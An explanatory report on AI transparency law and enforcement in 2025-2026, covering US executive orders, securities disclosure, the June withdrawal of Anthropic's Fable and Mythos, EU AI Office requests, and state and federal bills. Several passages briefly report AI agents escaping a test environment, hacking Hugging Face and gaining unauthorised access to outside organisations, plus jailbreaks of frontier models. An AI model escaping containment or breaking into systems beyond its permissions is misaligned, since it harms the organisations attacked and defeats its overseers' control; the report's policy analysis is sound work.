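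### What federal law required

President Biden ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, according to Platformer. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. The public would not have learned much if the order had been restored, because the results went to officials.

By April 2026 the main federal arrangement was voluntary testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, examines models that companies choose to submit. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in 2024. In the week after the Axios column, Google, Microsoft and xAI promised it early access to their models.

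The White House was also trying to weaken the states' rules. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). His officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop transparency bills, Platformer reported.

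California's laws stayed in force. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the agencies were slow to carry out this one. Five days before the column, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that three steps due on March 11 were still unfinished or unannounced.

"Requires zero transparency" was accurate if it referred to federal rules written for AI, but too broad as a description of all federal law. Securities law already required listed companies, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, to publish a great deal about their businesses.

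### What securities law makes a company reveal

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public changed what it had to disclose more than any AI law had. As a listed company, it must publish audited annual accounts, regular updates between them, and prompt notices of certain major events. It must also describe its main risks, important lawsuits, executives' pay and largest shareholders.

The test for most of this information is whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. A company that hides or misstates material information can face investor lawsuits and SEC action, so enforcement is much stronger than under California's AI laws.

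Some information about AI risk meets that test. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had made enormous commitments to buy computing power and that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. An investor would want to know about the threshold because Anthropic's safety policy could require costly precautions once the company reaches it.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, whose interests differ from everyone else's. A prospectus doesn't have to list the books in the training data unless legal claims over them could be expensive enough to matter to shareholders. It doesn't have to give the model's size or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model harmed strangers at little cost to the company, the harm might not be material. SB 53 has the opposite emphasis, since it expressly excludes falls in share value from the damage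 that counts towards a catastrophe.

A large company can also report its financial results without stating what any one model cost to build, so a stock market listing doesn't guarantee openness about AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and IBM were all listed in 2025, when their scores on the transparency index ranged from 31 to 95.

### The June order against Fable and Mythos

Mythos Preview led the White House to reconsider its opposition to regulation. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. By May 2026 the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to the New York Times report that Platformer quoted.

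Officials already had some influence as customers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after they failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, while other agencies were testing Mythos Preview. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, warned in Axios' *AI+ Government* (May 1, 2026) that "regulating by contract" gives one agency the power to set policy for the whole administration.

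On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, called a scaled-back version of one he had planned to issue two weeks earlier. This was apparently the "cyber executive order" that officials soon accused Anthropic of failing to honour.

The dispute came to a head three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *AI+* (2026) gives this account of the next day, mostly from a source at Anthropic:

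- At about 1 p.m., the government phoned Anthropic and told it to withdraw Fable and Mythos because of a national security threat, which it did not explain. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.
- At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

Export controls are federal rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. They can also cover giving technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The letter would have barred users in allied countries and foreign nationals living in America, including many of Anthropic's employees, from using the models. It did not directly forbid Americans to use them, but Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate American users from the rest.

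Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the order was justified. An administration official said in Axios' *They screwed us* that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Officials also complained that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos access to a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had always worked with the government on access and had withdrawn the foreign company's access without being threatened. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and that other models could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

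Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported Anthropic. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. In her view, Amazon's researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender would ask. She and more than 40 other security specialists signed a letter urging the government to reverse the decision. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides.

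Senior Anthropic staff then met officials from several agencies, and on June 30 the White House lifted the restrictions it had imposed 18 days earlier. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a government that insisted on it could block any powerful model.

### Power to stop a model without a duty to disclose

The June order showed that the federal government could use its power over exports to remove a model from public use within nine hours, without anyone having to publish anything. The public learned about the letter and Amazon's report because people described them to journalists. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes companies publish their risk assessments but gives the state no power to approve or block a release.

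VandeHei and Allen had warned about companies acting without oversight. After June, officials had more control over frontier models, but outsiders still could not see how officials used that control. On June 18, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures. According to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for details of how they test frontier models. The government then released 132 pages of records, which the group gave to the AI critic Gary Marcus. He reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records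 revealed the framework only "very partly".

### The start of European enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and reports more than 30 recipients.

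On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI agents that had broken into outside computer systems that summer. The EU can therefore stop models as well as require companies to disclose information about them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI systems. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests after deciding that the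 documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

Under the Act, officials could demand more than those documents, which they could not have done under a voluntary system. Legal experts disagree, however, about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

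### California's lawsuit and the bills in Congress

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation concerns OpenAI's safety precautions, not whether it disclosed enough.

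SB 53's reporting rule might not have covered the attack, because a model could hack several companies without meeting any of the rule's conditions. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

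Even when an incident qualifies, the public may learn little about it. Reports to California's emergency office are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that names no companies. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks when they report serious dangers to the authorities, but it does not protect them for telling the press.

Members of Congress proposed several federal laws in 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by December 4:

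| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions |

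All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Evaluations would give officials much more information than they have now, but the public would benefit only if the regulator or the company had to publish the results. Another bill, introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on September 24, would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation that lasted more than four days could therefore cost more than California's maximum.

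### The case for a federal disclosure law

The legislatures of California and New York gave almost the same reason for acting. They found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every company's information was consistent or sufficient. The wide range of scores in the transparency index supports this finding.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended SB 53 as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A federal law would apply nationwide and could give the information to agencies with more expertise. A state emergency office is poorly placed to judge whether a model can hack into a bank, but the National Security Agency has people who do that kind of work.

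Anthropic has also called for strong regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed such appeals as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. His suspicion is reasonable for costly licences but less so for SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. Writer, a startup, also scored far higher than Google in the transparency index, so large companies aren't the only ones that can afford detailed disclosure.

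### The case against it

The risk reports that SB 53 requires add little work for the largest companies, because they already write long system cards and may use them to comply. Vance argued in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That objection is stronger against AB 2013 than against SB 53, because AB 2013 has no revenue threshold and can apply to an individual who releases a small generative model.

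Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Google and Anthropic fear that disclosing training details would help competitors, and a disclosure rule without exceptions could reduce the reward for finding better methods. The usual solution is for companies to give the details to a regulator in confidence, as in the EU. That may be enough for the regulator to catch a dangerous model, but authors and the rest of the public would learn nothing more. Addressing the column's concern about public understanding would require companies to give up some secrets.

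Companies also argue that openness can help attackers. SB 53 lets them remove details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but it relies on them to decide which details those are. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Legislation may be too slow for the technology. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling the public a stronger model in eight months. A duty to publish whatever tests a company runs should last longer than a law that sets technical limits, which can quickly become outdated. However, the computing-power threshold for that duty may also become outdated, since developers could learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

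The White House's complaint about "50 discordant" state laws is an argument for one national rule. California and New York have prepared for such a rule by allowing for a company to meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal one. Their laws are also similar enough that a company can reuse most of its compliance work from one state in the other. Overriding these laws without a federal replacement would eliminate the disclosure requirements along with the conflict between them.

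Some critics distrust the officials who would enforce a federal law. Platformer described fears that the administration would use a licensing system to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies. The June order makes those fears easier to understand, because Anthropic lost access to its market within hours and officials did not publish their grounds. A disclosure law gives officials less leverage, since a company doesn't need their permission to release a model. Officials could still investigate their critics more readily than their allies, which is a reason to let courts decide the penalties, as SB 53 does.
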